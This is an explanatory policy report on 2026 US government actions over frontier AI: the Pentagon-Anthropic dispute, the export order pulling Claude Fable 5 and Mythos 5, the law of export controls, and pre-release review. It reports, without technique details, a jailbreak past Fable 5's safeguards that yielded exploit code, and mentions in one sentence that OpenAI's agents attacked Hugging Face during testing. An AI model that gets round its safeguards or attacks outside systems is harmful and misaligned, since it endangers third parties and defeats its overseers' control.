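Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department. OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for all lawful purposes. It said the contract also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and the use of its models to direct autonomous weapons, but the wording it published tied these limits largely to existing law and Pentagon policy. Within days, after criticism, OpenAI announced stronger language on surveillance. In a leaked memo to Anthropic staff, Amodei dismissed the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal as "safety theater".

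OpenAI also said it would run its models only in the cloud, with safety systems under its own control. If it does, it will have more practical power to block a military request than Anthropic had with Claude Gov. The Pentagon seems to have objected more to a contract that gave the vendor the final say than to technical safeguards.

In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for civilian agencies, proposed similar terms for AI bought across the government. Its draft would let agencies use a system for any lawful government purpose and would bar systems from refusing work because of the vendor's policies. The second requirement goes further because it would affect how developers train their models as well as what they write in their contracts. Many companies would probably need a separate version of their models for government customers.

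### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president who misuses the military but have no say over Amodei. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor of critical technology reserving control over lawful military uses. As a practical example, Michael said that at a meeting in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. If his account is right, no commander could sensibly plan around such a term. A military that buys from a dozen AI companies also can't easily keep track of a dozen sets of moral rules.

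This is a strong reason to refuse Anthropic's terms, but a much weaker one to punish the company for offering them. Hegseth himself said he had many other vendors, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to one, so Anthropic did not have much of a veto. The Pentagon replied that ending its own contract would not remove Claude from its subcontractors' products. That is a fair concern, but Michael never mentioned it in his memo, and Judge Lin noted that ordinary procurement rules already deal with unsuitable subcontractors.

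The democratic argument would be stronger if every frontier developer imposed the same exceptions, because a few executives would then set military policy. Even then, it would support a decision by Congress more than one by the defence secretary. Congress has not legislated on either of Anthropic's exceptions, so "all lawful uses" leaves much of the decision to the department that wants to use the models.

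Trade associations for government contractors told Judge Lin that their members feared the government would treat them as it had treated Anthropic, without any findings or process. Anthropic was still fighting both cases in June, when the Commerce Department used export law to restrict foreign access to two of the company's models.

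## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Three days later it switched both off for all customers worldwide, because the Commerce Department had barred it from letting foreigners use the models without a licence. The order lasted 18 days. No court ruled on it, and several lawyers who have analysed it doubt that export law authorises such an order.

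### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for the public and had safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of vetted organisations, which used it to find and fix software flaws under a programme called Project Glasswing. Glasswing partners had received an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, in April. News reports often call both Glasswing models "Mythos", but the June order named only Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

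Anthropic's choice of partners for the April model had already upset officials. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that the administration approved a list of 111 more organisations, many of them abroad, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 others. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecommunications company after the government asked. Even so, the National Security Agency was reportedly pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out.

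The government knew about the launch in advance. A person close to Anthropic said that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Another source told Axios only that officials had not objected (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026).

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else, and they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

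An Anthropic source says the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without explaining the threat. An administration official says officials had already spent hours trying to persuade the company. At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required the company to have a licence to supply either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the copy quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

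### How serious the flaw was

David Sacks, a White House adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. He wrote that a trusted partner had demonstrated a jailbreak (a way past a model's safeguards) that allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon". He said officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. In his letter, Lutnick gave a different reason, the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or similar countries would get the models. Semafor also reported that officials suspected a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the basis for this suspicion was unclear and that Anthropic says officials never raised it.

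Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, called the jailbreak narrow and said that it had turned up a few minor, previously known software flaws. On June 30 Anthropic added that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had found the same flaws in its tests. It also disclosed that Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws, which it had not mentioned on June 12. It said every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models.

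Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic.

Anthropic has better evidence than officials about what Amazon's researchers got the model to do, because it named the models it compared, while officials have mostly offered descriptions. But officials may have worried less about these particular flaws than about what the bypass implied. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 exploits software flaws more effectively than any other model, and that probably no model can be made immune to jailbreaks. Someone who believed both claims could reasonably want Fable 5 withdrawn after even a minor bypass. However, the same reasoning applied on launch day, when officials let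 the release go ahead.

Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models (S&P Global, 2026). Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have since tested both the original and improved safeguards and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. If so, the researchers' view is closer to Anthropic's than to Sacks's.

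The jailbreak also does little to explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get around and went only to vetted partners. The earlier quarrel over foreign partners explains that restriction better. Some observers suspected retaliation for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection. An administration official told Axios that Anthropic was singled out because no other model had passed the level Mythos had reached.

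### From an export ban to a list of approved users

Export regulations define a "foreign person" as anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, plus any organisation not incorporated in the United States. Under that definition, Americans could legally have kept using both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and the order took effect immediately. With a few weeks' notice, it could probably have asked business customers to vouch for their staff and kept part of the service running. The export order ended up blocking release to Americans too, and the lack of notice contributed to this as much as the licence requirement did.

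| Period | Who could use the models without a licence | Who had access in practice |
|---|---|---|
| June 12 to 26 | Americans and permanent residents in the United States | No customers |
| June 26 to 30 | The same, plus foreign staff of Anthropic and of approved organisations, for Mythos 5 only | Approved organisations, for Mythos 5, as Anthropic reconnected them |
| From July 1 | Everyone the June order had covered | The public worldwide, for Fable 5; approved US organisations, for Mythos 5 |

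Anthropic's engineers went to Washington that first weekend and met officials almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick sent a second letter, which Axios quotes in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign employees. The annex listed more than 100 American companies and agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On the same day OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

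Being on the list did not change the legal position of a company with only American staff, because it had never needed a licence. The company regained access because Anthropic reconnected the organisations on the list and left the others waiting. By then, the Commerce Department was using an export statute to decide which Americans could use an American product.

Lutnick withdrew the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Anthropic says that before releasing a model that advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards and have engineers on hand during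 the tests. It also says it will tell officials quickly about serious jailbreaks, show them its threat reports before publication, and provide dedicated research teams and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing. It said it would work towards a voluntary industry-wide standard.

Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens users' requests and the model's answers. It blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also stops a larger number of harmless coding requests, which Anthropic passes to an older model.

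Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scale rates a jailbreak on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it needs and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first of these criteria if Anthropic's tests are right. Officials had no agreed scale in June, and Lutnick published no test that Anthropic could pass to get the order lifted.

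Few of these terms concern exports. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic also kept coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners could have Mythos 5, even though none of them now needed a licence. A person familiar with the events had told Axios on June 13 that this was "a de-facto licensing regime". Kessler came close to agreeing in July, when he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review in the president's June 2 order.

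### The two provisions in the letter

Lutnick's order was an is-informed letter, a kind BIS has sent fairly often to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that these letters usually concern particular buyers and that BIS often follows them with a public rule. Lutnick's letter was new in covering every foreigner in the world.

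Lutnick cited two sources of authority. The first, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), a provision of the Export Control Reform Act, covers emerging technologies essential to national security. It sets out two steps. Several agencies first identify a technology through a process that must include public notice and comment. The commerce secretary may then control it, including through interim controls such as a letter to one company. Lutnick took the second step, but it is doubtful that the government had completed the first for models like these. On June 18, four House members, two from each party, pressed him on this in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026).

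Kessler later answered that is-informed letters, unlike licences, do not need sign-off from other departments. That may be right about letters in general, but it does not settle whether the government had properly identified the technology before Lutnick wrote this one.

The secretary also may not use § 4817 to control anything described in § 1702(b), the part of sanctions law that protects "informational materials" such as books and films. Congress wrote this protection into § 4817 itself, although Harvard Law Review treats it as missing from the export regulations. It is an open question whether a model or its answers would count as informational materials.

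The second provision, 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) require a licence for "specific exports" when there is an "unacceptable risk" that they will reach military intelligence in certain countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lists China, Russia, Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, Venezuela, Iran and North Korea, among others. It limits the users to intelligence or reconnaissance bodies of the armed forces, and the uses to work on military equipment that supports them, so it would not cover a criminal gang that used Fable 5 to rob a bank.

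Commerce's best argument rests on the word "diversion". Chinese users can reach American models through proxies and shared accounts, so a customer in an allied country might pass access on. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the worry about foreign military intelligence a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using this provision against every foreign person regardless of country or purpose. The provision also requires BIS to presume that it should refuse any licence application. Anthropic was therefore unlikely to get the models back by applying for the licences Lutnick described, which gave it a strong reason to negotiate.

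### Is a prompt and a reply an export?

Both provisions apply only if something counts as an export or a deemed export. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question and receives an answer, the possible exports are the model's weights, the answer and the access itself.

Rozenshtein (2026) argues in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the weights are the easiest thing to fit into export law because they are the technology itself. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who works directly with the weights probably receives a release of technology. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when customers use the model, so a control on the weights would not affect customers.

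Anthropic does send the models' answers to users. Export law defines "technology" as information necessary to develop, produce or use something, and Rozenshtein suggests that instructions for a cyberattack could qualify if they help someone use controlled hacking tools. That theory might support a licence requirement for some dangerous answers, but not for a summary of a lease. To ban all use, Commerce would have to argue that Anthropic's filters were too weak to block dangerous answers, which depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak. Mayer Brown also points out that Lutnick never identified which controlled items the models were necessary for.

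The order depended on treating remote access as an export, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had advised companies for years that it was not one. In 2009 BIS concluded that selling computing capacity over the internet was a service outside the export regulations. In 2011 it added that a cloud provider needs no deemed-export licence for its foreign IT administrators, because the provider is not exporting anything (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2013). A third opinion answered a company's question about software that customers use online without downloading it (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2014). The law firm Mayer Brown reads the three opinions as consistently holding that remote use is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. All three were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

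A 2016 BIS rule supports the same conclusion. Under the rule, technology is "released" only when someone actually learns something about it, so potential access is not enough. A Fable 5 user never sees the weights, the design or the source code.

Commerce could reply that users can still extract the technology through distillation, and that Anthropic has often accused Chinese companies of doing so. Harvard Law Review answers with a comparison to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and convert it into object code, which computers run. A skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from the object code, but under the regulations, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export. If that kind of extraction does not count as a release, distillation probably should not either.

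This comparison works better for a foreign student in Boston than for a customer in Toronto, because the object-code exception covers only releases inside the United States. A company that sends object code abroad is still exporting it. For users abroad, Anthropic would do better to make the simpler argument that the model never leaves its servers.

The older opinions are not a complete defence either, because they answered particular companies' questions about storage, computing power and ordinary software, and none of those services could write attack code on request. BIS could argue that the new facts justify a new reading, but it would normally need to explain the change, and Lutnick's letter contained no explanation. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research organisation LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated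 published computer code as protected speech.

### The Remote Access Security Act and the Legion lawsuit

Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown both read the Remote Access Security Act, which the House had passed in January, as a sign that BIS did not yet have power over remote access. Courts tend to give little weight to bills that Congress has not enacted, and a supporter could say that this one only clarifies existing law. But BIS supported the bill, which would have made it awkward for the government to tell a judge that the bill was unnecessary.

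Even if the bill had become law, it would not have fixed every defect in the June order. It would have given BIS power over remote access to controlled items, but BIS would still have had to show that Fable 5 was a controlled item.

Legion LegalTech, an American company whose software drafts and manages legal cases, sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that the company had been building Fable 5 into its products and that its developers in Canada had lost access. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing among other things that Lutnick had exceeded his authority under the Export Control Reform Act.

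A week later Lutnick withdrew the order, and Legion dropped the case once access returned. Diana Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process", according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. After the withdrawal, a judge would probably have found nothing left to decide. An 18-day order can do a great deal of damage and still end before a court rules on it, which leaves BIS free to try the same legal theory again.

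### Customers, foreign staff and allies

Fable 5 had been public for less than four days, and Anthropic's other models stayed available, so many customers could go back to an older one. Security teams using the new models to find flaws in their own systems had a harder time replacing them. The shutdown also came as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, counts the risk of another shutdown among the threats to that sale.

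The order also applied to Anthropic's own staff, including engineers on work visas. Rozenshtein points out that some of them were people Anthropic might have needed to fix the jailbreak. Many other foreign-born engineers were not "foreign persons" under the rules, because they were citizens or permanent residents. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, therefore overstate the effect when they conclude that such a ban locks out most engineers at leading AI companies, where they write that up to 70 per cent of technical staff are foreign-born. For four days after June 26, Anthropic's foreign staff could use Mythos 5 without a licence but needed one for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

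Lutnick made no exception for allies. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and British users lost the model along with everyone else. Al Carns, a British MP, said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using it. In France, the former prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, called the shutdown a "wake-up call". Amodei and Trump attended the G7 summit in France that week, where Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI rules.

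Competitors promoted alternatives after the shutdown. The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, and advertised it as something any business could download and run on its own hardware. A Japanese company, Sakana, advertised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser see these releases as responses to the order. The marketing probably was, but the models must already have been well under way, because a model cannot be trained overnight. Graylin and Rosenwasser also report that Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2 per cent of traffic on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many models, in late 2024 to a majority in 2026. Most of that growth probably came before June, so the order can explain little of it. The order did give foreign governments and businesses a new reason to keep a model that Washington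 cannot switch off.

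## Executive Order 14409 and the review of models before release

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 ten days before the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Fable 5. The order was meant to settle how officials and AI companies would handle such models. It called for a voluntary review before release and gave agencies 60 days to design it. Officials therefore dealt with the first two such models, Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6, before any procedure existed. They finished the design in August but have not made it public.

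### What the order provides

The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses the classified hacking test to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The director first consults the National Cyber Director (the White House's cybersecurity chief), the president's science adviser and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA. In the text printed in the Federal Register, hacking ability is the only criterion, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws would fall outside the order.

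Developers can ask during training whether their models are likely to be covered. If so, they can give the government access for up to 30 days "before they plan to release such models to other trusted partners". The period ends when the partners get the model, not when the public does, though news reports often shorten this to 30 days before release. The order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model to themselves, and states only that developers and officials will "collaborate" in choosing them.

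The order also directed the Treasury to work with the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. Strong models find flaws quickly, and several organisations scanning the same program will tend to find the same ones. The clearinghouse is supposed to coordinate the scanning, check which flaws are real and decide which patches should come first. A separate clause directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate, so the order is meant to widen access for defenders as well as slow the general release.

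Clause 3(c) states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This clause covers only the section on model review, and another clause preserves the agencies' existing legal powers, so the Commerce Department could impose an export licence on Fable 5 ten days later without contradicting the order. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that thought officials had turned the review into a licence could not sue them for breaking clause 3(c).

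Three days after the order, Trump signed a memorandum telling the national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff and to help companies secure their data centres. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises both documents. Under them, the NSA helps to guard the models, judges how dangerous they are and may use them. Because the NSA also breaks into foreign networks, it has its own reasons to want early access to a model that finds unknown flaws. The order calls for limits on how officials use a model during the review, but leaves the details to the framework, which nobody has published.

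### From 90 days to 30

Officials had considered something stricter. In May, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, compared the planned review to the way the Food and Drug Administration evaluates drugs, according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). A drug company cannot sell a new medicine without that agency's approval, so the comparison implied a licensing requirement.

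The draft that companies saw later that month was voluntary but gave the government up to 90 days. Trump planned to sign it in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected. He told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). Industry representatives had argued that a 90-day period would slow product releases, and some wanted only 14 days. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis, identifies one other notable change in the signed version, which added the commerce secretary to the officials the lead agencies must consult.

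It is hard to say how much the lost 60 days would have improved safety. Officials had reportedly tested Fable 5 before its launch, yet Amazon's researchers found a way around its safeguards within about two days of release. They may have been lucky or more skilled than the officials. But the episode suggests that the number and skill of the testers matter at least as much as the length of the review.

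### The testing centre and its agreements

The government already tested models through CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body. CAISI has had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024 and later renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities, MeriTalk reports. It added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can see what the underlying model can do. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

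These agreements are voluntary too, and CAISI has no power to delay a model's release. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes CAISI as a capable office that others have pushed aside. In April the White House removed its new head, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down its web page on the latest agreements without explanation. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its reports on models, at least while agencies implement the order, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

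CAISI's budget this year is about $15 million. Britain's AI Security Institute has almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. Transformer notes that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. These documents may understate CAISI's work, since companies probably cannot publish what it finds in classified tests. Still, cabinet members and White House staff made up most of the group that decided what to do about Fable 5 in June, and CAISI's evaluations seem to have had little influence on them.

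### GPT-5.6's limited preview

OpenAI was about to release GPT-5.6 when Anthropic's models went offline. The White House offices of the National Cyber Director and the science adviser asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. On June 24 Sam Altman discussed the model with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

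The preview began on June 26. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. Bloomberg reported that officials were approving access customer by customer, according to The Next Web (2026). Both accounts could be true, since a company that sends officials a list and waits for objections has in effect asked for approval.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default, because the process kept the best tools from users, businesses and network defenders. It said it had agreed to the process because this seemed the best way to get a wider release within weeks.

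CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On July 7 a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission to release the model, and OpenAI released it to the public two days later, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies" (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

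The thirteen-day delay was short, and OpenAI's tests gave some reason for caution. On one benchmark of hacking skill, GPT-5.6's strongest version did about as well as Mythos Preview while producing a third as much text. But OpenAI judged that the model fell below the most serious threshold in its safety policy, because in tests it found flaws in two web browsers but did not turn them into a complete working attack. Officials have not published the standard they applied, so outsiders cannot tell whether they disagreed with that judgement or just wanted time to check it.

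### Gold Eagle and the choice of partners

In July the administration launched the clearinghouse under the name Gold Eagle. The Treasury houses it, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and it was already receiving reports of flaws at launch, according to the White House (2026). A senior official told reporters that the clearinghouse would use closed models, including Anthropic's Mythos, to find flaws (CyberScoop). The Congressional Research Service noted in early July that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for a clearinghouse in the coming year's budget.

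CNBC then reported, citing its sources, that Gold Eagle would go beyond coordinating patches and that companies would need the government's agreement before including any partner in the launch of a new model. This would cover Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, a similar group for OpenAI's own cybersecurity model. Quartz (2026) summarises the report and includes the White House's denial that it approves releases by private companies.

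CNBC's report could still be right despite the denial, because the White House official addressed the timing and scope of releases, while CNBC reported on who gets a model first. But CNBC relied on anonymous sources, and the order gives the clearinghouse no authority over access. If officials do choose the partners through Gold Eagle, they are using it to control which customers get a model first, although Trump created it to fix software.

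It is reasonable to give officials some say in which companies get early access. An intelligence agency may know that a telecommunications company has ties to a hostile government when the developer does not, which was roughly the complaint about one of Anthropic's partners in the spring. Letting officials object to particular companies on security grounds would deal with that problem. If officials had to approve every company, they could also decide which banks, software firms and security companies get a head start of several weeks on their competitors.

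### The unpublished framework

The White House announced on August 3 that it had met its deadline for the voluntary framework, but did not disclose what the framework contains. The order classifies the hacking test and its threshold, but not the framework. However, an official said that the administration would not necessarily share an unclassified document with everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

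OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft of the framework. The next day, officials showed the final version to a larger group of companies but did not let them scan or photograph it, so some of those companies now work from memory. The public knows about its contents only from people who attended. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that the framework defines a covered model as a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. Officials from several offices carry out the review. During the 30 days, developers must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees can use it and log everyone who does. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release rather than early versions.

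Under the framework, a company that wants a model reviewed before release therefore has to protect it in ways that American law does not otherwise require. This requirement is probably the most useful part of the leaked version, since thieves have the most to gain from stealing a strong model just before its launch. The review also creates a risk, because the government then holds sensitive details of several companies' best models in its own systems, which the Congressional Research Service identifies as a likely target for attackers.

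The exclusion of open-weight models is harder to defend on security grounds. A developer can switch off a closed model if someone finds a dangerous flaw in its safeguards, as Anthropic did in June, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A review before release would therefore matter more for an open model. Officials may have excluded open models because American ones were not near the frontier, or to avoid holding back American competitors to Chinese companies such as Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 had just alarmed David Sacks.

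Secrecy also causes practical problems for the scheme. People in the industry told Semafor they worry that a company officials did not brief may stay out of the review because it does not know what it would be agreeing to. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules, objected that a framework meant to keep companies from endangering the public fails if only the companies know what is in it, according to Fortune (2026). Officials can fairly keep the hacking test secret, because developers could train their models to do badly on it, but that reason does not apply to the deadlines, the confidentiality terms or the name of the office that makes the decision.

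### The September accord

The final version of the framework also had no process for companies to report publicly on harm that models cause before their release, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Such harm had already occurred in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during internal testing. A review at the end of development could not have prevented that attack.

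On September 29 Trump and executives from Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and the same day he ordered federal agencies to use it where the law allows. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight, described in Business Standard's *US AI accord*. They will monitor their models' capabilities and behavior during training and after release, and try to keep the models from getting into other people's systems. An internal team and then an outside auditor will check that this monitoring works. An independent board committee will receive both sets of reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

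| | Framework under the June order | Accord of September 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | A model's release: early government access and the choice of first users | A company's supervision of its own models |
| Stage | Up to 30 days before partners get the model | Training, testing and use |
| Risks | Hacking in the order; "national security risks" in the leaked version | Mainly hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models entering systems unexpectedly |
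| Who checks | Government officials | Company staff, an auditor the company hires, and its board |
| Text | Unpublished | Published |

Neither document gives officials the legal power to stop a release. The accord has no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method, and the companies will work out the standards among themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's terms as "police yourselves". Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, is not among the six signatories.

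### The task force and its deadlines

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to accompany the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, one of the vice chairs is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who wrote the memo declaring Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth is a member. Anthropic therefore now discusses its safety controls with some of the people it is fighting in court.

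The task force has 120 days, until about February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on what the government's role should be. The charter allows an extension or a transfer of the work to a government agency. Under the charter, the industry has the main responsibility for managing risk, and the task force is to review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents. RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026) reports that at the first meeting, in mid-October, the members asked the president's science council, which Sacks co-chairs, to study cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models.

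According to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026), the task force also told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". It is unclear what officials would do to a company that failed to do so. When Trump announced the group, El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* found nothing that gave it a role in enforcing the accord. The accord also seems to have no legal force.

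In practice, the task force has taken on the follow-up. On December 3 its members met the six companies and agreed on dates, which CNA (2026) lists. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce how it will monitor its models. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will "aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is thus a month before the deadline for the standards. This is workable if the auditors help write the standards, but they would then not be very independent when judging the companies against them.

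### Is it licensing?

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* makes the fullest case that the review is voluntary in name only. The left-leaning think tank argues that several steps together amount to a licensing system, though no single step created one. In its account, officials set the standard, choose who gets early access and decide when the public may have the model, and the export order on Anthropic serves as an implied threat to any developer that declines. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also used the phrase "de facto licensing regime", so the charge does not come only from the president's opponents.

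The best evidence is how the two companies behaved. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause its new models. The export order followed the same day. Two weeks later OpenAI accepted a request that it openly disliked. OpenAI might have agreed anyway, since a source told Axios that it had started working with the administration on the release before Anthropic's shutdown. But it would have needed unusual confidence to refuse in late June.

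The administration answers that no law or regulation requires permission and that clause 3(c) rules out any such requirement. This is legally correct, but it is less convincing as a description of what happened. OpenAI planned an open launch and changed its plan because officials asked, and Lutnick himself had written about approving Fable 5.

"De facto licensing" is therefore a fair name for what happened in June and July 2026, but it is much harder to say whether it still fits. By early September OpenAI had released Astra, the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. Because the framework is secret and CAISI's public reports are on hold, outsiders cannot easily check whether officials reviewed Astra or what they asked for. Clayton's task force is also supposed to leave most of the work to companies, and Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI. The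 system could be fading into routine consultation, or companies may have learned to settle everything with officials before the public hears about it.

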